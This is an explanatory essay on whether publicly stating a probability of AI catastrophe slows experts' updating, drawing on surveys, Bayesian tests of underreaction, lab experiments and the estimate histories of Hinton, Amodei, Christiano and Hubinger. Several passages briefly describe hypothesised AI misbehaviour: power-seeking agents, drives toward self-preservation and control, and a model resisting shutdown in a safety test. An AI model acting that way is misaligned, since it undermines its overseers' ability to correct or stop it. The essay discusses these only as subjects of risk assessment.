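# Does stating a public probability of AI catastrophe make experts slower to update?

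## What a public probability of AI catastrophe is, and why it might slow updating

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and executives have published a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe means human extinction or some other loss from which humanity could never recover. Publishing a p(doom) may slow updating because other people can remember the estimate, and people sometimes defend positions because they have taken them. It is an open question whether this makes AI experts change their estimates too slowly when new evidence arrives. No known study has randomly assigned experts to publish or withhold a p(doom), so any answer has to rely on less direct evidence.

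On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act in line with human goals) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI might wipe out humanity. He estimated the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He was replying to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned. Maxwell (2026) reprinted the post in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and, according to The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), did not explain how extinction would happen.

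Hubinger's post does not say what would change that number, but his essay of late 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives part of an answer. Early in 2024 he had put odds on three ways in which training might produce a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend. He gave 5–10% to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, becoming a catastrophic problem by itself; 10–15% to reinforcement learning (training by reward) accidentally bringing out a malign persona; and 20–25% to reinforcement learning on long-running, real-world tasks creating an agent that seeks power. By late 2025 he had cut the pre-training figure to 1–5% because much larger models still behaved like predictors. He gave no new figures for the other two. He argued that the hard cases had not yet come up, because developers had done little training on long-running tasks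 and people could still check what the models were doing.

Those are odds of a catastrophic problem, not of extinction, and nobody can add them up to get the figure in the post. But a reader can use them to decide what to watch for. If developers trained models heavily on tasks such as running a business for profit, and oversight of systems smarter than people went well, Hubinger would need to explain an unchanged p(doom). Even then, "more than 10%" fits a credence of 11% or 60%, so Hubinger could move between the two without having to correct the published figure.

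### What counts as doom, and by when

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, observes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates that newspapers print side by side are often for different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists a 10–20% chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly", which might include many outcomes that people survive. As Axios reports them, neither estimate has Hubinger's ten-year limit.

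A stated probability of AI catastrophe can depend more on how "catastrophe" is defined than on who states it. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an unnamed researcher on the alignment team of a major AI laboratory gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity, both by 2100. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes another distinction that speakers often blur, between catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential risks, which don't allow recovery. An expert who switches between these events from one interview to the next will appear to have changed their mind, or will hide that they did.

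### How far researchers disagree

In the best-known survey on the question, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) collected answers in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version of the question, which set no deadline, was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*) reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to that version and found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

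Newer figures of this kind are scarce. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods in October 2025 that results of a 2024 round were coming soon; Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. That same month, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That is a view about policy, which a person could hold with a p(doom) of 2% or 50%.

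*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Those who thought that catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposing "uncontrollable agent" view is that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Safety researchers' agreement that people can always turn AIs off averaged 1.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.93 for academics.

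Respondents also differed in how familiar they were with the arguments. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Field's survey cannot show whether familiarity causes concern or the reverse, because people who already worry about AI read more about its risks. The sample is also limited, since one in ten of those invited replied and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

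### Credence and stated number

A person's stated p(doom) can differ from their credence, the probability they hold in private. In resignation posts that Maxwell quotes, Coxon alleges that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, and nobody has measured the gap. If Coxon is right, the public record understates what some insiders believe.

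An expert's belief and stated probability can each change without the other. An executive might grow much more worried over a year but keep repeating an old 10% because a new figure would make headlines. Another might give a lower number to a congressional committee than to a podcast host without having learned anything new. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. For machines that outperform people at every task, the date with a 50% probability was 17 years away with one form of the question and 34 years away with the other. A journalist who compares a quotation from 2023 with one from 2026 could therefore mistake a difference in wording or audience for a change in belief.

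### The causal claim

Updating means changing a credence in response to new evidence, and underreaction means changing it by less than the evidence warrants. Entrenchment is underreaction caused by having taken a position. Suppose an expert publishes a credence of 20%, and new evidence warrants 10%, but the expert moves only to 16%. The underreaction is six percentage points. If the same expert would have moved to 13% had they never published a number, then publication caused three of the six points, and those three are entrenchment. The other three have some other cause, such as inattention.

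Entrenchment could come from a wish to be consistent with oneself. A person who has written down 20% may start to treat it as what they believe and judge each new result from there. This doesn't require an audience, so writing the figure in a private notebook should have some of the same effect. An expert who states the figure publicly may also fear looking inconsistent to others. That fear may be stronger with AI risk than with most forecasts, because the public hears a high p(doom) as an alarm, and an expert who halves it risks being accused of frightening people for nothing.

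Employers and allies add to this pressure. Axios reported that many readers took Hubinger's post for a communications gaffe, or for fear marketing weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. An employee whose estimate gets that reception has to consider colleagues and investors before posting a different one. Field writes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults, so people can mistake a revised estimate for switching sides.

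People who have committed themselves may also look harder for support than for objections. Support for a figure near 10% is now easy to find. Kauk asked 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, the 2023 survey question and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. An expert who has said 10% and asks a chatbot will probably get a similar figure. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments and thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, so the agreement is weak evidence.

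Nothing in the number itself forces a correction, either. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that these probabilities rest on priors and judgment rather than data or a model. Hinton similarly told CNN, in a remark Scribner quotes, that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". If they are right, no formula turns a new observation into a new p(doom), and someone who doesn't want to change their estimate can always judge the observation too weak. Gold wants employees of AI companies to stop publishing the numbers, but grants that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs.

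### The opposite hypothesis

Publishing a probability might just as easily speed up updating. An expert who has never stated a number can move from 5% to 30% and sincerely remember having always been worried, or move from 30% to 5% without ever having to admit it. A dated public figure makes this harder, because critics can quote it, ask which assumption has failed, and ask again a year later. Some audiences also admire people who change their minds, which gives experts who care about those audiences a reason to revise publicly.

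The effect should be larger when experts also publish their reasons. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, set out the assumptions behind a low estimate so that readers could challenge them. A year later Robins revisited the same eleven claims, changed the probabilities of several, and published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. The estimate rose roughly sixfold even though the old figure had been in a headline. Robins was blogging in a personal capacity, though, and probably had less to lose than a head of research at an AI company. Better-known people have also made large public revisions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026.

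Hubinger's essay fits both hypotheses. The odds he stated in 2024 gave him something definite to revisit, and he lowered one of them. But he had rated that threat the least likely from the start, and the threat he had ranked highest two years earlier still concerned him most. An entrenched author would behave this way, but so would one who had been right about where the danger lay.

### Other reasons a number may not move

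An expert whose p(doom) has not changed for three years may have seen no relevant news. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Anyone who believes this should update very little when today's models behave well, however fast the technology advances. The AI Impacts surveys allow a comparison with experts who do not answer in public under their own names. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date by which machines were given an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2023 as in 2016. So a typical probability of catastrophe can stay the same for years without a public commitment. The comparison is loose because the mix of respondents changed between rounds and because a median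 can hold steady while individuals move in both directions.

Selection could produce the same pattern. People with firm views are probably more willing to publish a number, and they need more evidence to change their minds whether or not they publish. A study that compared experts who publish with experts who don't could therefore find slower updating among the publishers even if publishing had no effect. Self-selection also affects the numbers people give. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked an adapted version of the 2023 question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, along with changes to the wording and more than two years of progress in AI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*,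 three-quarters of a self-selected group of forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

The differences in worldview that Field describes can also keep experts from converging. If a model in a safety test tries to avoid being shut down, someone with the "controllable tool" view will see a software fault that engineers will fix, while someone with the "agent" view will see an early case of what they predicted. Both can update correctly from their own premises and still disagree as much as before, and each will think the other stubborn.

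### The experiment that would settle it

A proper test would ask several hundred experts, in confidence, for their credence that a specific event will happen by a specific date. The experimenters would then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would publish the number under their own names, one would write it down privately, and one would do neither. Over the next year or two, everyone would receive the same evidence at the same times and give new credences in confidence. If the publishers updated more slowly than the private writers, the audience would be the likely cause. If the private writers updated less than the third group, recording a number would be part of the cause too. The experimenters would also track the publishers' public statements to identify people whose credence changed while their stated number did not.

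An experiment to test this would need a large sample. If individual revisions had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, which is only a guess, detecting a three-point difference between two groups with 80% power would take about 175 experts in each. Recruiting that many is possible, since Grace and colleagues got 2,778 replies after writing to around 20,000 researchers. But Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger could not take part, because they have already stated their probabilities publicly and so can't be assigned to a group that stays quiet. The volunteers would mostly be researchers whose numbers few people would quote or remember, and a null result among them would be weak evidence about an expert whose p(doom) has been in the headlines.

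## How to tell whether someone updates too slowly

To call an expert slow to update, we need a standard for how far the evidence should have moved them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, provides one, and it is easiest to apply using odds. A p(doom) of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or one chance of catastrophe for every nine of avoiding it. Suppose a researcher at 10% learns of a result that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the odds are multiplied by three, which gives 3 to 9, or three chances in twelve, which is 25%.

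Now suppose the researcher goes only 30% of the way and says 14.5%. A month later, with no further news, they cover 30% of the remaining distance and say 17.65%, and a month after that they say 19.9%. The researcher had all the evidence when they made the first revision, so anyone else who knew it could have predicted the second and third. Predictable revisions that continue in the same direction as the first indicate underreaction.

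People disagree about how much a given piece of evidence should change a real p(doom). For example, holders of Field's "tool" and "agent" views would disagree about how much to update on a model that resists being shut down. The most useful tests therefore use only the sequence of a person's estimates, not the evidence behind them.

### Which changes a person can foresee

The tests rely on the rule that a rational person's probability estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. A researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% but expects, on average, to put it at 20% next year already has a reason to say 20% today.

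That average can be zero even when one direction is much more likely than the other. Suppose the result in the example is a failed safety test, with a 60% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if not. At a p(doom) of 10%, the overall chance of failure is 24%. A failure would raise the researcher's estimate by 15 points to 25%, and a pass would lower it by 4.7 points to 5.3%. The researcher should expect a fall to be about three times as likely as a rise, but the average change is still zero because the rise would be about three times as large.

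The chance of a credence ever reaching k times its present value is therefore at most 1/k. If the researcher at 10% thought they had a 60% chance of reaching 20%, their average future credence would be at least 12%, even if it fell to zero in every other case. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this limit to people who dismiss the danger. Someone at 1% should give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever being at 10%. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99% sure of doom should give themselves at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

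Carlsmith criticises people who fully expect AI to improve and still become much more worried whenever a better model appears. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart", and who puts doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes their overall p(doom) 18%. If they could have foreseen that seeing such a model would raise their estimate to 50%, they should have said 42% all along. He thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then, which implies a risk of only about 8% once such systems exist. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened than that. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate, even though he had already published the 5%.

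Sometimes a person can reasonably expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall, and a sign a mile ahead will show whether there is one. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger. The passenger's risk of death is therefore 8%, and they are 80% sure that it will soon rise to 10%. Similarly, if someone thinks that human-level AI will probably arrive and will probably turn out fine, their p(doom) should rise gradually as the technology gets closer and fall later if it proves safe. So a slow rise alongside AI progress doesn't prove that they are updating too slowly. But the rise should be limited, and a passenger who jumps to 50% after learning only that there is a waterfall can't have had good grounds for saying 8%.

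People can also use the rule as an excuse not to update. Someone who once put the probability of doom at one in five million, and now finds 20% plausible, might reason that they should have been almost certain never to reach 20%, and so keep their new estimate low. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number. He suspects, though, that social motives such as embarrassment, tribal loyalty and concern for status hold people back more than respect for their past reasoning does.

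### Correlated revisions

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned the no-predictable-direction rule into a test. An investigator takes a person's successive forecasts of the same event and checks whether each revision is correlated with the one before. If every forecast uses all the information available at the time, the correlation should be zero. The slow researcher's revisions are 4.5, 3.15 and 2.2 points, each 70% of the last, whereas a prompt researcher's would be 15, 0 and 0. Nordhaus found positive correlations in 50 of 51 tests on economic and energy forecasts.

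Few people have revised a public p(doom) often enough for this test. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, dealt with a similar shortage by pooling forecasts of different events. With AI one could pool different experts instead, but they all follow the same news, so fifty experts raising their estimates after the same model release is little more evidence than one expert doing so. Each expert's forecasts must also be about the same event. "Within the next decade" ends in 2034 if said in 2024 and in 2036 if said in 2026, so a difference between the probabilities given in those two years isn't a revision.

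### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) proposes a test that compares movement with uncertainty reduction. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, and its reduction is the starting value minus the final one. For a rational person, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of evidence arrives. On average, then, people who keep changing their minds should become more certain, and people who become much more certain should have revised their probabilities along the way.

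The proof takes one line of algebra. For a revision from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q). Since a rational person's q equals p on average, this difference is zero on average.

In the safety-test example, the prompt updater moves to the right figure at once, and the slow updater eventually gets there by covering 30% of the remaining distance at each step.

| What happens | Chance | Movement, prompt updater | Movement, slow updater | Uncertainty reduction |
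|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test fails, 10% → 25% | 24% | 0.0225 | 0.0040 | −0.0975 |
| Test passes, 10% → 5.3% | 76% | 0.0022 | 0.0004 | 0.0401 |
| Average | | 0.0071 | 0.0013 | 0.0071 |

On average, the prompt updater's movement matches the reduction in uncertainty, while the slow updater's is less than a fifth of what it should be. But an investigator who saw only one path would misjudge them. Even the slow updater seems to overreact after a failed test, because they have moved while becoming less certain, and even the prompt updater seems to update too slowly after a pass.

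The history of a single expert's p(doom) can prove that it moved too much, but never that the expert underreacted. By the bounds in Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper, a rational person who starts at 10% will exceed a total movement of 1.64 less than 5% of the time. Exceeding it would take eleven swings of forty points each. There is no matching lower limit on movement. In their example, a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. An observer's credence that he will win rises slightly with each day without a gaffe, and if he does win, that credence has reached 100% in tiny steps, though the observer made no mistake.

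The movement test works better with many people, and it can catch a kind of slowness that Nordhaus's test tends to miss. Augenblick and Rabin model underreaction by raising the multiplier in Bayes' rule to a power below one. With a power of one half, evidence that should multiply the odds by 3 multiplies them by only 1.73, so a researcher at 10% moves to 16.1%. The researcher doesn't catch up later, so their next revision depends on new evidence and need not resemble the last. In simulations with a milder bias, a power of 0.85, the movement test detected the problem in 63% of samples of 100 people, compared with 14% for a simple correlation test. With ten people the rates were 13% and 8%, barely above the 5% at which such tests should flag rational people by chance. Each simulated person had also received 100 pieces of evidence, far more than the number of revisions in any public p(doom)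 record.

Random variation can also hide underreaction. If a stated p(doom) varies with mood or the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, this adds about 0.005 of movement to each revision on average, four times the slow updater's total in the table. Carlsmith describes this kind of variation in himself. On some days he can't see how things go well, and on others the case for doom seems oddly specific.

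A bigger problem is that the movement test can't detect complete entrenchment. Someone who says 10% every year, whatever happens, passes because their movement and their reduction in uncertainty are both zero. Augenblick and Rabin accept this because the person may not have seen the evidence. They add that ignoring glaring evidence is different, but their test can't distinguish the two cases. Nordhaus's test doesn't help either, because it measures the correlation between revisions and this person makes none. The only way to identify a completely entrenched expert is to compare them with other people who saw the same evidence.

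### Why forecast errors don't help

Economists often test whether forecasters update too slowly by comparing their forecasts with what happened. If forecasters' estimates usually turn out to be too low even after they raise them, they didn't raise them enough. This test requires a forecast error, the gap between forecast and outcome, and a p(doom) has none until a catastrophe happens or the deadline passes. Even then there would be only one outcome to learn from, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to run the test. If the deadline is 2035 and no catastrophe has happened by then, everyone who gave a probability above zero will have erred in the same direction, whether they said 2% or 90%.

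The missing outcome can also distort tests on revisions. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly over the period, and learns nothing except that it hasn't happened yet. If they update correctly, their credence falls by about one point a year until it reaches zero. Total movement is about 0.001 while uncertainty falls by 0.09, so the expert seems to have moved only about a ninetieth as much as they should, with every revision in the same direction. The rest of the expected movement comes from the one case in ten where the credence jumps to 100%, and if the catastrophe is extinction, no surviving dataset will include that case. The distortion is small for experts who place most of the risk far in the future and large for those who expect to find out soon.

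### Updating with no audience

Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the experimenters set the probabilities and know the right answer. Participants also have no public position to defend, so their errors give a baseline for how people update without an audience.

Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told 279 online participants about firms that were either good or bad. Good firms' share prices grew by 100 a month on average and bad firms' by 0. After seeing one month's growth, participants estimated how likely the firm was to be good (an inference) and, in a separate part of the experiment, how much growth to expect the next month (a forecast). Both questions had the same correct numerical answer. The average update for inferences was 14.3 points when it should have been 23.3, and 61% of answers were underreactions. The average update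 for forecasts was 32.7, and 54% of answers were overreactions.

Much of the difference came from shortcuts. In 30% of inferences, participants didn't change their probability at all. In their forecasts, 20% of answers treated the firm as certainly good or certainly bad, and another 12% repeated the growth figure they had just seen. So people often fail to update even with no reputation at stake. Participants had entered the starting probability themselves, which might have slightly committed them to it privately, but the experimenters had given them all the information they needed to calculate it.

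Estimating p(doom) could be a matter of inference or forecasting. Judging whether AI systems are hard to align means inferring a hidden fact, while judging whether AI will kill everyone means forecasting an outcome. The closest match is probably a version of the experiment in which prices went up or down and participants forecast the probability of a rise. There the average forecast moved about three-quarters as far as it should have, and the average inference about three-fifths. If experts behave similarly, they would fall short by a quarter or more even without publishing a number, and only a larger shortfall would count as entrenchment. How far the result carries over is uncertain. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information*, Fan argues that to understand biased reactions outside the laboratory, we first need to know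 how people picture the problem they face.

The strength of the evidence also matters. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. People made too little of strong signals and too much of weak ones, treating the very weakest as twice as strong as they were. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at signals that were right 64% of the time, a multiplier of about 1.8. By their fitted formula, people would treat a multiplier of 3 as about 2.6. If the formula holds for starting points other than the 50% used in the experiment, the researcher at 10% would then go to 22% instead of 25%.

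Much of the news about AI risk, such as a new benchmark score or open letter, is weak evidence, so given these results, experts might change their estimates too much between major events and too little after them. Forecasts may also move too much when the deadline is far away. Augenblick and colleagues found that prices in the market for stock-index options moved too much when expiry was months away, but not in the last two weeks. When Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers forecasting geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. A public p(doom) that barely moves might therefore be more unusual than it seems.

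Expertise could have the opposite effect. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), Chan, Charness and colleagues showed participants a grid of a hundred black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to thirty seconds. The share of white squares set the starting probability that a randomly chosen square was white. Participants then received a hint about the chosen square's colour that was right 60% or 80% of the time. After the longer viewings, they were more confident in their starting estimate and gave the hint less weight, although confidence in the estimate shouldn't change a Bayesian's average update. Everyone did the short viewings first, so the order might explain some of the difference. But practice made people more accurate in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, which suggests that practice alone wouldn't increase underreaction. Someone who has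 spent ten years thinking about AI risk may be slow to update because they feel sure of their starting estimate, whether or not they have published it.

Theory doesn't yet provide a single baseline either. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) proposes a model in which people pay too little attention to the features that determine how strong a piece of evidence is. Neglecting one feature produces the familiar pattern of overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence, but neglecting several can produce overreaction to both. The paper's experiments support the model. An investigator therefore can't subtract a standard laboratory rate of underreaction from an expert's record and attribute the remainder to entrenchment.

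## Individual experts who have published a number, 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton has stated a p(doom) often enough for readers to compare his estimates from year to year. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10%, according to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. In December 2024 a BBC radio interviewer asked whether he had changed his mind about that estimate. Hinton said he hadn't really, then gave a range of 10–20% for human extinction within thirty years. His estimates have stayed within that range since, but they haven't always been for the same event or deadline.

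| Date | Hinton's probability | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | None reported |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from people | None reported |
| August 2026 | 10–20% | "Doom", not defined further | None reported |
| September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills everyone | 10 years (implied) |
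| October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | The next few decades |

The April 2025 figure comes from a CBS interview. Fortune reported that Hinton was talking about machines that "take control away from us", an outcome some people might survive. dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises another interview, in which he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". He gave 10–20% again on 12 August 2026, in the CNN interview from which Scribner took his remark about gut feelings.

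An expert who gives a range can update a lot without changing their public answer. Hinton, for example, could move from 10% to 20% after learning something 2.25 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and still give interviewers the same range.

His deadlines have moved much more than his probabilities. On 9 September 2026 he told the BBC programme Newsnight that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer. 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports the interview and notes that he didn't explain the change. If he once spread a 10% risk evenly over forty years, only 2.5 points of it would have fallen in the first ten. If he now puts the whole 10% in the next ten years, his estimate for the coming decade has quadrupled, though the headline number is still 10%. But a month later he gave the Guardian 10–20% for "the next few decades",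 so his deadline may be as rough as his probability.

The Guardian interview also suggests why Hinton might not bother to adjust his number. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in September that Hinton's predictions were all wrong and that the figure had no basis in science or research. According to 字母榜, Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and he compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. A number that serves as a warning doesn't have to follow the evidence closely, because nobody would get into the car at 7% or 15% either.

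Many websites also quote Hinton as saying in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave 10–20% to allow for people who thought the risk was lower. His reported remarks from 2026 don't draw this distinction. If he still draws it, his own estimate could fall from 60% to 40% with hardly any change in the figure he gives reporters, which depends mostly on what his colleagues think.

### Amodei, Musk and Christiano

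In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. He included misuse of AI and conflicts over it as well as failures of the models themselves. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which writers sometimes misreport as a chance of extinction. It is unclear whether he changed his mind in between. Going from 10% to 25% would be a large update, but he may just have rounded to the top of a range he still held. Scribner's list from September 2026 repeats the 10–25% range without a date. A reader who compares it with a 2023 list will conclude that Amodei hasn't changed his estimate, but both lists may contain the same quotation.

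Elon Musk and Hinton have each cited the other's number. In March 2024 Musk said that AI might end humanity and that he probably agreed with Hinton about the odds, at 10% or 20%. In the CBS interview a year later, Hinton said that he agreed with Musk on 10–20%, but he was talking about a loss of control. Scribner now lists Musk at around 20%. If experts treat one another's published figures as evidence, this kind of agreement can keep them from updating even if nobody is defending their own figure.

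Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defined his terms far more carefully. In an essay of April 2023 he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period. He also warned readers not to take the figures too seriously. He wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything.

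In September 2026 Christiano wrote that recent progress had changed his view. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He announced that he had become more worried about the near future despite having three precise estimates on record. Nobody can calculate how much he revised his view, because the 2023 takeover estimate had no calendar deadline and "meaningful" could mean 3% or 30%.

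### People whose views have no usable number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, objects to exchanging p(doom)s. One reader suggested that he had started the practice with a 2022 essay about humanity's poor odds. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reply that the essay was about improving the odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". His pessimism is still public, and he recently co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If public commitment slows updating, publishing a book with that title should slow it at least as much as stating a percentage.

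Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a prominent sceptic, wrote in April 2026 that any estimate is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He could raise his estimate a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, without having to take that statement back. Scribner lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99%. If he saw evidence that was a hundred times as likely if AI turns out safe as if it doesn't, his estimate would fall only to 99%, and most readers would think he had ignored the evidence.

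### The September 2026 statements

Hubinger gave his figure of "more than 10%" in reply to Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's first post had 169 million views within a week, according to Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Constantin (2026), *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, and argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

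Hubinger began his post by agreeing with Coxon. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but gave no probability. Nolan also points out that Hubinger's figure was close to a result from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical researcher gave 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The number was not unusual, but it was new for a named employee of a leading AI company to state it in support of a colleague who had just resigned.

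The reactions were mostly about whether Hubinger and Coxon should have spoken at all. A Pentagon official called the warning a "doom loop", Constantin reports, and President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Lawmakers and the EU called for limits on AI. The political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned how Coxon could be so sure after only weeks in the job. Gold pointed out that Hubinger had graduated from college in 2019, and argued that most people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science will wrongly assume that a mature field supports the number. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sides with the people giving warnings and complains that industry insiders and political groups amplified a campaign against them.

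None of these critics attacked Hubinger for contradicting an earlier estimate. An expert who watched the episode would learn that publishing a number draws criticism, and might decide to say "meaningful risk" next time, as Christiano did. The episode is much weaker evidence that *changing* a number draws criticism. If Hubinger went down to 3% next year, he might be criticized for it, or he might get credit. Less than three months have passed, which is too little time to find out.

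Reporters misreported the number within days. Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10%" to "10%", and 凤凰网科技 attributed the estimate to Coxon. If Coxon publishes a p(doom) of 5%, readers of the 凤凰网科技 report will see a revision he never made. Researchers who compile p(doom) histories from news stories will pick up errors like these unless they check the original posts.

### Arguments against exchanging numbers

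Yudkowsky's first complaint is that a single p(doom) doesn't depend on what people do. One person may say 5% because they think AI is easy to align, while another says 5% because they expect governments to stop its development in time. If governments then do nothing, the second person should become much more worried, but the first shouldn't change their estimate. He says two people with the same number can therefore have "wildly different models" of the problem. He also argues that most people have no training in calibration (matching stated probabilities to how often things happen), and that forcing an intuition into a number may damage the intuition.

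Yudkowsky's last objection comes closest to a claim about slow updating. He thinks p(doom) works socially like "some sort of weird astrological sign" and that this doesn't help people think "in an unpressured way" about the underlying questions. Writers on AI risk forums make a similar charge, calling p(doom) a badge of group membership. They complain that some people use a high number to show that they belong, and that opponents use the habit of giving numbers to dismiss the whole group. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's remarks adds that people with high and low estimates often tell others to ignore anyone on the wrong side. If that is right, an expert who revises a p(doom) far enough risks losing an audience. But neither Yudkowsky nor the forum writers give an example of someone who kept a number because of this pressure.

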